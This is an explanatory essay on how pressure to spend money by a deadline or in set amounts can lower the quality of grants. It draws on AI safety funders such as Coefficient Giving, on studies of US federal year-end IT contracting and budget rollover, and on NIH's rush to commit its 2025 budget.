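# Disbursement pressure and the quality of grants in fast-growing AI safety funding

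## What is disbursement pressure?

Disbursement pressure is any incentive to spend money by a certain date, or in a certain amount, that is independent of the merit of the projects funded. A ministry that must return unspent money in December is under such pressure. So is a development bank whose directors count the loans approved each year, or a foundation that has promised to give away a fixed share of its wealth. The worry in each case is that the funder will check projects less carefully and accept weaker ones.

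Scholars of foreign aid have written about disbursement pressure since the 1970s. Monkam (2012), in *International donor agencies' incentive structures and foreign aid effectiveness*, calls it the "Money-Moving Syndrome", in which the quantity of aid becomes a goal in itself, as important as the aid's effectiveness or more so. Monkam's survey of the literature begins with Judith Tendler, who in 1975 described the push to move money at USAID, the US aid agency. USAID's dependence on yearly appropriations from Congress did not fully explain the pressure, because Tendler found it just as great at the World Bank, which did not depend on them.

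AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is a newer case because its funding has multiplied within a few years. Some grants support research groups such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their operators. Others support training programmes for newcomers, such as the MATS fellowship and BlueDot Impact. AI evaluation, which tests what AI models can or will do, also relies on donors. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which is itself funded largely by such grants, gives the example of METR, a nonprofit known for tracking how long a task AI models can complete. Donors have also funded a fellowship in practical policy skills and a campaign against a US moratorium on state AI laws.

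The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded overwhelmingly by the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to OpenAI, has a programme for what it calls AI resilience. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures have a joint call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on what countries other than the US and China can do. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), an Ohio State University note on private money for AI research, mentions Schmidt Sciences alongside Coefficient. AI companies give too, sometimes in kind. Thinking Machines Lab offers outside researchers credits on its own model-training service, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

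### The life of a grant

A funder finds a project, reviews it, awards the money, pays it out, and at some point checks the results. Review means judging an application before the award. An audit is a check after the award of either how the grantee used the money or what the project produced.

Grants.gov, the US government's portal for grants, describes the public version of this sequence in *The Grant Lifecycle*. An agency announces a programme and waits for applications. According to *Pre-Award Phase*, staff first check that each application has the required parts, without judging their quality. Then a panel, commonly of three or more independent experts, scores the applications separately and meets to discuss them. Officials review the budget line by line. In the example timeline of *What Is the Grant Lifecycle* (2016), applicants have 30 to 60 days to apply, review takes one to three months,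 and the whole pre-award phase lasts about four months. After the award, the recipient files financial and progress reports, officials may visit, and auditors may ask questions. The grant closes only when the agency has reviewed the final reports.

A private funder can work quite differently. Most Coefficient Giving grants start with an investigator who finds a person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, or four to six for complex and multi-year commitments, and takes up around 20 hours of the applicant's time. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar grants than on calculation. Because applicants may present the facts in their own favour,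 grantmakers also ask former colleagues and neutral experts.

Senior staff then decide, usually within a week or two. An outside partner, such as a community foundation, does the legal checks and makes the payment. Coefficient says that more than 99.5% of the grants its staff conditionally approve are funded, and that most exceptions occur because grantees change their plans. So if the investigator and a few senior colleagues miss a weakness, nobody later in the process is likely to catch it.

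Every figure about funding depends on whether it counts commitments or disbursements. A commitment is a promise of money to a grantee, which the OECD's *Concept of commitment in DAC statistics* (2022) defines as a firm written obligation, with the funds behind it, for a specified amount and purpose. A disbursement is the payment itself. The gap between the two is short at Coefficient, where in 2024 the median grant to a US nonprofit outside the universities took 22 days from approval to payment, and the median grant to a foreign university took 76. For government aid the gap can run to several years, according to the OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance*, and donor countries record a bilateral commitment at its full value however long the payments take. Commitments may therefore reach a record in a year when payments are modest.

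One recent grant shows both sides of this. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes funding for Resolution, a new group that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The base sum is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. This is staged funding, in which later parts of a grant are conditional on demonstrated results or needs. The base includes a small budget for regranting, which lets Resolution make its own grants.

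For the final check, Coefficient does not ask for formal written reports by default, but an investigator contacts most grantees about every six months. The closest thing to an audit happens when a grantee wants a renewal, and the investigator reviews progress since the last grant before making the case for another.

### What gives way when time is short

Some steps in grantmaking are hard to shorten. Officials are legally responsible for eligibility checks and due diligence, and a missing form is visible in the file. Discretionary steps are the most likely to be dropped, such as looking for a better candidate, calling a second reference, asking an outside expert, arguing over the budget, or visiting a year later. The file usually doesn't show that an investigator with more time would have done them.

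Funders already shorten the approval process for some grants. Some Coefficient funds skip the first written exchange with senior staff for applicants from an open call and for renewals not much larger than the previous grant. Certain senior staff also have a small pool for "discretionary" grants outside the standard approval process. In its earlier years, as Open Philanthropy, the organisation let a programme officer do up to a tenth of their grantmaking this way, with a much shorter approval and some basic checks against risks to the funder. These shortcuts are reasonable because a renewal has a track record behind it and a small pool limits the damage. They become a problem if a funder in a hurry extends them to large first-time grants.

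Speed is weak evidence of carelessness. Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, while Coefficient says complex commitments usually take four to six months. Astralis Foundation expects to give its applicants a final decision within eight weeks. But six weeks can allow as much checking as five months if more people work on the case or the funder already knows the team, and making $52 million conditional lets the funder put off part of its judgement until there is work to assess. Slow funders are not necessarily thorough, either, since much of the wait may be queueing. Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors share the work of judging projects, puts the average wait for a charitable grant at six months or more.

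Heavy review can also coexist with strong pressure to approve. According to a Center for Global Development post on the World Bank, getting a loan approved and disbursed is a full-time job because the Bank's board has added many requirements over the years. Managers go through many rounds of review before the vote, but they give far less attention to the stage at which a project succeeds or fails.

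### Where the pressure comes from

It has four main sources, and a funder can be subject to several of them at once.

- Money that expires: US federal agencies can no longer commit most of their one-year money after 30 September, and spending jumps in the last weeks before that date.
- Targets for volume or absorption: the World Bank gauges its activity by loans approved and disbursed, so a drop in lending looks like a failure to do its job.
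- Legal or promised payout rates: US tax law obliges private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year.
- A funder's own belief that time is short: Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of AI safety projects, opens with the warning that the world is not ready for transformative AI, meaning AI that would remake society.

Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, money expires when a higher authority takes back what the funder has not spent or committed by a set date. The usual remedy is rollover, which lets the funder carry unspent money into the next budget period. If the rule only requires the funder to commit the money by the deadline, not disburse it, staff will hurry to sign grants but can take their time over the payments.

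Absorption is the share of an allotted budget that the recipient has spent, and an absorption target is a goal for that share, such as those that govern the European Union's regional funds. Absorptive capacity, by contrast, is how much money a field or organisation can use well in a given time. A region can reach full absorption by spending far beyond its absorptive capacity. Pay can also depend on the volume of money. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons, for example, receive 2% of the money that donors allocate to them. The effect is probably mild there, since donors see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit anything and can leave at any time.

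Payout promises vary widely in how binding they are. Researchers who interviewed more than 175 staff of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, and others involved in its aid found strong pressure to disburse, above all at the end of the budget year, as Monkam recounts. They traced it partly to Sweden's commitment to raise its aid to 1% of national income, and partly to the fear that uncommitted money would look unnecessary and be cut from later budgets. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. That pledge sets a total but no schedule, so it creates no pressure to give in any particular year. TNW reports that some forecasts of AI philanthropy assume a 10% annual payout, which is weaker still because it obliges nobody to give.

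The belief that time is short differs from the other sources of disbursement pressure because no authority punishes a funder who waits. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argues in the 80,000 Hours guide that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars to "just sit in an account for another year". The funder still has that money a year later, so the delay is a loss only if the money is less useful by then, as people who expect transformative AI soon believe.

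They may well be right about particular grants. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. She thinks the organisation they went on to found would probably not have got its grant if the decision had been slower. Timing was part of that project's merit, so approving it quickly was good judgement. Belief turns into disbursement pressure when it leads funders to hurry all their grants, including those to projects that would lose nothing by waiting for a better plan.

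### Quality loss, waste and fraud

The bar is the lowest expected value at which a funder still makes a grant. Coefficient's bar for global health is that each dollar should help people more than 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not apply that multiplier to AI safety, where staff use their judgement to set the bar.

Quality loss is a fall in the average value that funded projects produce per dollar. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on projects that yield 10 units of good per million, for a total of 100 units. The next year it spends $20 million, but the best projects left for the second $10 million yield only 6 units per million. The total rises to 160 units, while the average falls from 10 to 8 units per million. Quality has fallen by a fifth, but the funder may still have been right to spend the extra money.

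Whether the funder has wasted money depends on what else the second $10 million could have done. Money is wasted when it goes to a project worth less than the best other use of that money, now or later. If the best alternative yields 5 units per million, nothing has been wasted. If the funder could have held the money for a year and then found projects that yield 7, it has given up 10 units by spending early, even though every project it funded did some good. Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, the answer also depends on whose alternatives count. The agency may have no other use for expiring money, but for the taxpayer the alternative is whatever the treasury would have done with the refund.

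*Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, defines waste more narrowly, as careless, extravagant or purposeless spending. Its examples are of poor housekeeping, such as an agency that spent more than $35 million on software fines and unused licences because it had lost track of what it had already bought. Fraud means obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, as determined by a court or similar body. Waste need not break any law, so an auditor who looks only for false invoices will pass a well-documented study that nobody needed.

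A grant should be judged by whether it was a good bet given what the funder knew at the time. A failed project doesn't prove waste, since a funder who backs long shots expects most of them to fail. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety grantmakers do regret particular grants by this standard, and blame poor judgement or faulty research. They regret others because they did harm, such as advocacy that set off a political backlash or shoddy research that discredited a promising approach. Harmful grants lower the average more than grants that achieve nothing, and outsiders would struggle to spot them in the accounts. According to Lightcone Commons, very few reliable signs distinguish a good grant from a bad one, and even fewer are ones that applicants can't game.

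## How can pressure to spend lower the quality of grants?

An agency can waste money at the end of the year even if none of its officials is careless. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, explain how with a model of a US agency that spends a budget from Congress over two half-years and loses any money left at the end. The agency can't tell in advance how useful later spending will be, because a flu outbreak may raise its needs or prices may fall. Within each half-year, each extra dollar does less good than the last, either because the agency funds its best projects first or because a fixed number of contracting staff have less time for each project.

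So the agency keeps a reserve in the first half of the year in case needs are high in the second. In the second half it has no reason to save, so it spends everything that remains. Returning money gains it nothing and may lead to a smaller budget next year, as staff at Sida feared. On average, the agency spends more in the second half and gets less for each dollar. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when the last dollar is worth less to the agency than it costs society. If needs in the second half turn out to be low, the agency spends some of its reserve wastefully in this sense.

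Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the budget is $10 million, each half-year is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and a given sum does three times as much good in a busy half as in a quiet one. Suppose also that spending four times as much in a half-year does only twice as much good. If the first half is quiet, the agency's best plan is to spend $2 million and hold back $8 million. If the second half is quiet too, the agency spends all $8 million on needs no greater than before, and the average dollar does half as much good as in the first half, even though the plan was the right one given the deadline.

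A year-end rush of spending doesn't prove waste, though. Liebman and Mahoney also considered an agency that leaves until last the work whose timing hardly matters, which would produce the same rush with no loss of quality. The rush suggests waste only if the late projects turn out worse, as they did among large federal IT projects.

A private funder doesn't lose the money it leaves unspent, but holding money back may still hurt its reputation. In 2021 GiveWell, a nonprofit that directs donations to global health programmes, decided to keep about $110 million for the following year, a fifth of what it expected to raise. GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) explains that the projects then available were much less cost-effective than those it expected to find over the next few years. Some groups objected because they worried about the message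 this sent to donors who wanted to do the most good that year, according to Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (2021).

### A lower bar

A funder who has to place a fixed sum works down its list of applicants until the money runs out, so the last grant sets the bar, however weak it is. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical study of how panels and committees go wrong, compares this rule with a bar fixed in advance. It considers 100 candidates for 10 places, where the candidates' average quality drifts without anyone noticing. Picking the top ten captures 96% of the quality that a perfect judge would get, whatever the drift. With the fixed bar, the share falls from 85% to 64% as the average drifts, mostly because places stay empty.

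That comparison seems to favour spending the full amount only because it gives no value to unfilled places, just as a use-it-or-lose-it rule gives no value to unspent money. A funder who can save the money for a stronger year gains something from each place left unfilled. Arbuzov accepts that a fixed number of awards becomes a drawback when a weak pool justifies fewer.

Funders change their cost-effectiveness bars as their budgets change. When GiveWell expected to raise less money, it planned to increase its bar from 6 to 10 times the cost-effectiveness of giving people cash, so the money it had held over from 2021 probably did more good than it would have at the time. In 2026 it lowered its bar from 8 to 6. Coefficient Giving's global health bar had risen to roughly 2,100 in 2023, partly because its assets had declined, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Its largest funder's assets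 have since grown by about half, and it is now cutting the bar from 2,000 to 1,000.

There's a good argument for that cut. Coefficient puts its new bar at about 4.5 in GiveWell's units, much closer to GiveWell's own. When two funders have very different bars, moving money from the one with the lower bar to the one with the higher bar does more good with the same money. A funder that has become permanently richer should also accept projects it used to turn down. Disbursement pressure, by contrast, lowers the bar because the funder gives too little weight to what the money could do next year.

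### Less review per grant

A funder's budget can grow much faster than its team of experienced reviewers. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of donors in the field, puts Coefficient's expected AI safety giving for 2026 at $1 billion and its staff for that work at 70, or about $14 million per person. For the OpenAI Foundation, it lists $250 million and two people.

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Each extra approval stops some good grants as well as bad ones, so removing one lets more of both through. Funders can also hire staff before their spending grows. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and may reach $1 billion in 2026, and its *Scaling Our Impact,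 With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) lists rapid growth in research capacity as one of two main goals for the year.

Some of the clearest evidence on hurried review comes from patents. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used more than a million US applications decided between 2002 and 2012 to follow examiners through promotions that each cut the time allowed per application by 10 to 15%. The patent office generally assigns applications at random within a field, so they could compare the same examiner's decisions with more time and with less. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the most time-consuming kind of rejection. When review time fell by about half, their grant rate rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents were probably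 weaker, since inventors had less success getting the same inventions past the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

Grant reviewers who are short of time may not lean towards approval as patent examiners do. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time must grant it. Most funders presume the opposite and reject an application unless someone is persuaded by it. Under that rule, hurry should cause random errors in both directions. But when staff have to spend money by a certain date, they need a reason to refuse an application rather than a reason to approve it, and the patent result becomes a fair guide.

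Random errors in review also lower quality. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, modelled a journal or conference whose review scores become noisier as reviewers take on more papers. In their model, doubling the noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%, even though the acceptance rate stays the same. Their estimates from ICLR, an AI conference, between 2017 and 2025 fit the assumption that noise grows with volume, but results from NeurIPS, another large AI conference, do not. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate panels. The panels disagreed about as often both times, although NeurIPS had five times as many submissions in 2021. This may be because a conference can recruit more reviewers as it grows.

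People close to AI safety funding disagree about how much a long investigation improves grant decisions. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by a team leader at Coefficient, pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund hires temporary grantmakers to look into groups for a month or two, then sends millions of dollars to those that seem good and underfunded. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The team leader replied that Coefficient sometimes knows things that count against those groups. He or she also wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choices, but neither side had results to settle the question.

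### Larger grants to familiar grantees

Investigating a $10 million grant doesn't take ten times as long as investigating a $1 million grant, so a grantmaker who is short of time can move more money by making larger grants. The Coefficient post says a new grantmaker is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Someone who spends two months on each investigation, one at a time, makes six grants a year. Those grants would have to average $5 million to total $30 million, and about $17 million to total $100 million.

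According to the post, spotting a gap, recruiting a founder and helping to set up a new group take far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or answering an application. A hurried funder will therefore tend to give more to groups it already knows. Their track records help, but the tenth million dollars for an excellent group may do less good than the first million for a good one.

An investigator who overrated a group the first time is likely to overrate it again. Arbuzov distinguishes chance errors, which change from one judgement to the next, from lasting preferences, which a judge brings to every one. Adding colleagues with similar training barely reduces the effect of lasting preferences. A panel of twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

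Coefficient has so far pushed against this tilt somewhat by moving staff time towards creating new grantees and closing an open call for proposals to make room for that work.

### Dearer people and fewer check-ups

Funding can also grow faster than the number of people able to do the work. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who cost $200,000 each, and funding rises from $20 million to $30 million. If only ten more qualified people are available and funders compete until they have spent everything, the average cost rises to about $273,000. Spending rises by half, but the amount of research rises by only a tenth. Funders who were in no hurry to spend also pay the higher rate. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for top talent. Higher salaries do add research if they attract good people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

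Follow-up suffers for the simpler reason that nobody chases a late site visit the way applicants chase a late decision. A grantmaker who speaks to 12 grantees twice a year makes 24 calls. If the number of grantees rises to 36 and the number of calls stays the same, each grantee gets one call every eighteen months, and a one-year grant could end before the first. The Coefficient team leader admits that staff don't have the capacity to look into every grantee's new claims of need every few months. Thin monitoring can therefore leave a good group short of money as well as keep a bad one going.

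### A worked example

A small model shows what happens when a funder lowers its bar and its review gets worse at the same time. Suppose the true quality of applicants follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a project at 0 is average, not worthless. The funder can't see quality, only a review score on the same kind of scale. The score's correlation with quality is r, where 1 would mean perfect review and 0 a lottery. The funder supports the top share p of applicants by score.

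Let z be the cut-off score, the one that only a share p of applicants exceed, and φ(z) the height of the bell curve at that point. The average score of the funded projects is φ(z)/p. But part of a high score is luck, so an applicant with a score of s has, on average, a quality of only r × s. Putting the two together:

average quality of funded projects = r × φ(z) / p

The last project funded, right at the cut-off, has an expected quality of r × z.

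For careful review by a single reviewer, r = 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. It implies that two independent reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.25, and Tang and colleagues cite a study of 4,000 British grant proposals where the correlation between reviewers was as low as 0.2. If the funder takes the top 10%, then z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the average quality is 0.5 × 0.1755 / 0.10, or 0.88. The table gives the other cases, using r = 0.3 for hurried review.

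| Applicants | Funded | r | Average quality | Total quality | Last grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 8.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 17.4 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 10.4 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 26.3 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 15.8 | 0.38 |

Going from 10 grants to 30 cuts the average value of a grant by a third but nearly doubles the total. Hurried review removes most of that gain, so the funder spends three times as much for a total only 19% higher than with 10 grants. Haste worsens the choice of the best ten projects as well as the next twenty, and the top ten are worth 5.3 instead of 8.8.

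Whether the extra grants are wasteful again depends on what else the funder could do with the money. Suppose it could save the money and make grants worth 0.4 each next year. With careful review, it should set the cut-off score at 0.8, which 21 of the 100 applicants clear. With hurried review, it should set the cut-off at 1.33, which only 9 clear. So a funder with less time to review should make fewer grants, but disbursement pressure pushes it to make more.

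The funder may not notice the loss because, as Arbuzov's model shows, the winners of a noisy contest tend to be those whose scores contain the largest errors. Suppose reviewers record quality plus their own random error, without rescaling. The ten winners chosen by careful review would then have an average score of 3.5, and the thirty chosen by hurried review an average of 3.9, because larger errors produce more extreme scores. Scores would rise while true quality fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

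Higher prices are a separate problem. If each grant costs 36% more, as in the pay example, the money for 30 grants pays for only 22. With careful review, the total falls from 17.4 to 14.8.

The last two rows of the table show the hopeful case, in which new money triples the number of applicants without lowering their quality. The funder is again taking the top tenth, and with careful review the average doesn't fall. But 300 applications need three times as much reviewing, and without that extra reviewing the average drops to 0.53. The pool may also get weaker. Tang and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work in which noisier review encourages people to submit weaker papers, which adds to the load and makes review noisier still.

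### What the model leaves out

If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 applicants will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is good but not extraordinary. But the value of grants may be much more uneven, with perhaps one project in a hundred doing more good than all the others together. If reviewers can't recognise that project in advance, funding 30 projects instead of 10 triples the chance of including it, and the expected value per grant doesn't fall. If they can recognise it, it was already in the top ten, and the other 20 grants add little. The case for lowering the bar when a few projects matter most therefore depends on reviewers being bad at identifying them.

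The model also treats each year's grants as separate. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire, plan and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A grant that looks marginal now might create a group that can use much larger sums well later. That need for time is also a reason for caution, because a group that needs a year to hire ten good people can't hire thirty in that year just because it has more money.

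Finally, funders can learn which teams or approaches to avoid from grants that turn out badly, and so review the next round more accurately. In the model, that would mean a higher r next year, and it could justify some grants below the bar. But funders have to follow up on grants to learn from them, so a funder that cuts follow-up to save time loses most of this benefit.

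## What happened when US agencies had to spend before a deadline?

Liebman and Mahoney tested their reserve model on federal contracts, where it predicts a rush of weaker spending before the 30 September deadline. These purchases from private firms came to $538 billion in 2009, about 15% of federal spending. Most other federal spending can't bunch up in September. Benefits and interest payments don't run on annual budgets, and agencies can't easily use up spare money by hiring, because they would have to pay the new staff the next year too.

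The records covered 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Spending surged at every major agency, and the last week's share ranged from 3.6% at the Department of Transportation to 20.4% at the State Department.

Agencies can't legally use expiring money for next year's needs, so they can't order a year's worth of fuel, and only 0.7% of fuel spending fell in the last week of the fiscal year. The share was 18% for furniture and 29% for new buildings and other structures, which an agency can plausibly say it needs now but could have bought earlier in the year.

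A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that at 9pm every 30 September, when the fiscal year ended in Washington, he got a call asking if he could use some money in the three hours he had left. The contract data support his story. As a share of each zone's annual total, spending on the last day of the fiscal year on contracts under $100,000, the threshold for stricter oversight, was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern one.

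Late budgets seem to make the rush worse. Congress didn't finish its spending bills on time in any year between 2000 and 2009. In years when the bills came ten weeks later, the last month's share of contract spending was about one percentage point higher, on a base of about 15%.

### How good were the late projects?

To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used the IT Dashboard, a public website on which 27 agencies report the progress of their major IT projects. Their sample had 686 projects with $130 billion of planned spending. Each project has a rating from 0 to 10, the average of three scores: one for keeping to budget, one for keeping to schedule, and one for how likely the agency's chief information officer (CIO) thinks the project is to reach its goals. If the CIO's score is lower than the average, it replaces the average.

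Of the money that agencies committed in the last week of the year, 25.8% went to projects in the lowest of five rating bands, against 3.0% in the rest of the year. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published version of the paper, gives these figures as percentages of projects, which makes bad projects sound much more common than they were. By number, 8.5% of last-week projects were in the lowest band, against 2.9% of the others. Leaving out the Department of Justice, which had different rules, that works out at 17 of 577 projects in the rest of the year and eight of 94 in the last week, and those eight received about a quarter of that week's money.

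With various controls for year, agency and project type, the odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for spending in the last week before the deadline. When every project counts equally regardless of size, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Ratings therefore dropped among ordinary projects too, but a few very large failures account for much of the headline result.

The ratings are a weak point because the whole drop came from the CIOs' judgements. Year-end projects did no worse on cost or schedule, though those measures can miss problems, since agencies can reset a target after missing it. So the result depends on the opinions of officials, who might mark a project down because they remember the rush in which it began. Liebman and Mahoney checked for this by comparing CIOs who had been at their agency for more than three years with newer ones, and found a drop in both groups.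 The drop was larger for the longer-serving CIOs, as one would expect if memory played a part, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the groups differed.

The sample also included only projects still running in March 2010. The worst late projects may have ended early, and the best earlier ones may already have finished, so Liebman and Mahoney think they understated the gap.

The contracts show some signs of haste. In the last week before the deadline, the share of competitive contract spending that went to contracts with only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 20%. Contracts that reimburse the supplier's costs, which often need extra layers of approval, became 3.2 percentage points less common. Liebman and Mahoney couldn't say how much of the drop in quality came from hurried work and how much from agencies leaving their least important projects until the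 end.

A study of private firms avoids the problem of subjective ratings. Chicago Booth Review's *How the Budgeting Tail Wags the Corporate Dog* describes work by Paul Décaire and Denis Sosyura on managers who must return unspent budgets to the company at the end of the year. When managers with a surplus spent heavily late in the year, sales and profit margins tended to be lower afterwards.

### A later study that found no drop

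Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, went back to the IT Dashboard with data for 2014 to 2017 and found no sign that year-end projects were worse. Of their 208 projects, 57 began in the last month of the fiscal year. The CIOs rated these 4.11 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rest 3.90. The year-end projects also had about the same cost overruns and delays as the others.

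| | Liebman and Mahoney | Fichtner and Albanese |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 686, active in March 2010 | 208, from 2014 to 2017 |
| Late period | Last week | Last month |
| Late projects | 95 | 57 |
| Main comparison | Weighted by spending, with controls | Each project counts once, no controls |
| Late projects' ratings | Lower | Slightly higher |

September projects were rated slightly higher than the others, but the difference could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about as large as the difference itself. Still, if the typical September project had been much worse than the others, a sample of this size would probably have shown it.

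The longer period explains part of the disagreement. Only about half of September's contract spending falls in the last week, so a monthly comparison mixes rushed contracts with three weeks of more ordinary ones. Liebman and Mahoney also found a smaller drop when they looked at the whole month. The odds of a higher rating were 0.42 times those of other projects, compared with 0.18 for the last week in their fullest analysis. But that is still a drop, so the disagreement must have other causes too.

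One explanation is probably that each project counts equally, so a few huge failures among the 57 would barely move the average. Fichtner and Albanese accept that a small number of contracts may account for most of the waste. Another is noise in the ratings. They cite a 2016 Government Accountability Office check of 25 IT programmes, which found that chief information officers had understated the risk of 19. Unreliable ratings make a real difference harder to detect, so they cast more doubt on a finding of no difference than on a finding of a large one.

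Fichtner and Albanese also compared almost 32,000 contracts at the Departments of Energy and State. Agencies were very slightly more likely to invite competing bids in the last month than earlier. That doesn't contradict the rise in single bids, because an agency can open a contract to competition but leave firms too little time to respond.

Both studies are best read as showing that the spending rush certainly happened, and that large IT projects begun in its last few days were worse than others. There is much less evidence about small purchases, the rest of September, or non-IT spending.

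### Letting agencies keep unspent money

In 1992 the Department of Justice gained the right to roll over unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and related purchases, and to use it for up to five years. Liebman and Mahoney found that Justice did only 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies. For its other spending, which it couldn't roll over, its last-week share was 9.3%, slightly above the 8.5% at other agencies, so the department wasn't simply better at planning.

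The evidence on quality is much thinner. Only one of Justice's 15 projects on the Dashboard began in the last week. That project had the highest rating of the 15, but one project can't show that rollover prevents a drop in quality.

Liebman and Mahoney estimated what rollover would be worth across government by fitting their model to the size of the September rush and the fall in ratings. They concluded that an agency with full rollover could do as much good with 87% of its budget, a gain of 13%. Some of the gain comes from letting agencies use last year's savings for urgent needs early in the year. A different assumption about how fast the value of extra spending falls raised the estimate to 20.5%. Both figures assume that CIO ratings are a fair guide to value, so they are better read as a sign that the gain could be large than as a forecast.

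Rollover works only if Congress leaves the saved money alone and does not cut the next budget to offset the savings. If Congress cuts a dollar for every dollar saved, the agency has no reason to save and will spend everything in September as before. The Justice Department had some reason to worry about this, because Senator Tom Coburn complained in 2008 that the department kept billions of unspent dollars that should have gone back to taxpayers.

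In the model, agencies achieve more than half of the full gain even if they see only a 25% chance that Congress will keep its promise, because the last projects they fund in September are worth so little. Letting agencies keep only half of their savings is worse than letting them keep everything, since they would still have a reason to fund weak projects. The office that saved the money also needs to be the one that keeps it, or each office will go on using up its allocation.

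The rollover period can be short. A one-month grace period brings 41% of the full gain, two months 66% and four months 90%. The end of the grace period doesn't cause a new rush, because agencies can spend the old money first and keep the new budget as their reserve. Congress usually passes its budgets late, so agencies would often have spent the old money by then, and Congress would be less tempted to take it back.

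Letting agencies roll over unspent money also has drawbacks. Congress loses some control over the agencies, and without a deadline, good projects may languish in the bureaucracy.

That last drawback matters more if officials leave work until the deadline because they procrastinate. Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, used UK data to argue against the explanation that departments hold back a reserve, and proposed procrastination instead. If he is right, rollover could let officials put the work off for longer. He proposes imposing charges on departments' budgets and varying them over the year, which smooths out spending in his model.

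Liebman and Mahoney tested whether late projects rate lower because the least capable contracting staff also finish late. They compared late and early projects from the same contracting office and still found ratings about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for late projects on the ten-point scale, although one of the two estimates was very imprecise. This makes it less likely that bad offices explain the drop, but procrastination could still play a part, since a good office might also leave its hardest contracts until last. The Justice Department's rollover of $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006 doesn't settle the question either, because it could reflect prudent saving, slow work or both.

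### The National Institutes of Health in 2025 and 2026

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, faced unusually severe year-end spending pressure in 2025. The agency held no grant review meetings between 22 January and 3 March because the new administration had stopped it from publishing legally required notices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025). From May to July, its commitments for the year were about 20% behind those of 2024, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from AAMC, the association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals. In August GAO found that the health department had broken the law by withholding NIH money.

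NIH still committed its whole budget by 30 September. One way it caught up was by paying for grants years in advance. A typical NIH grant runs for four or five years, but the agency normally pays for one year at a time. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year would take $500,000 from this year's budget, or $2.5 million if NIH paid for the whole grant at once. So an agency short of time can commit five times as much money with the same number of decisions.

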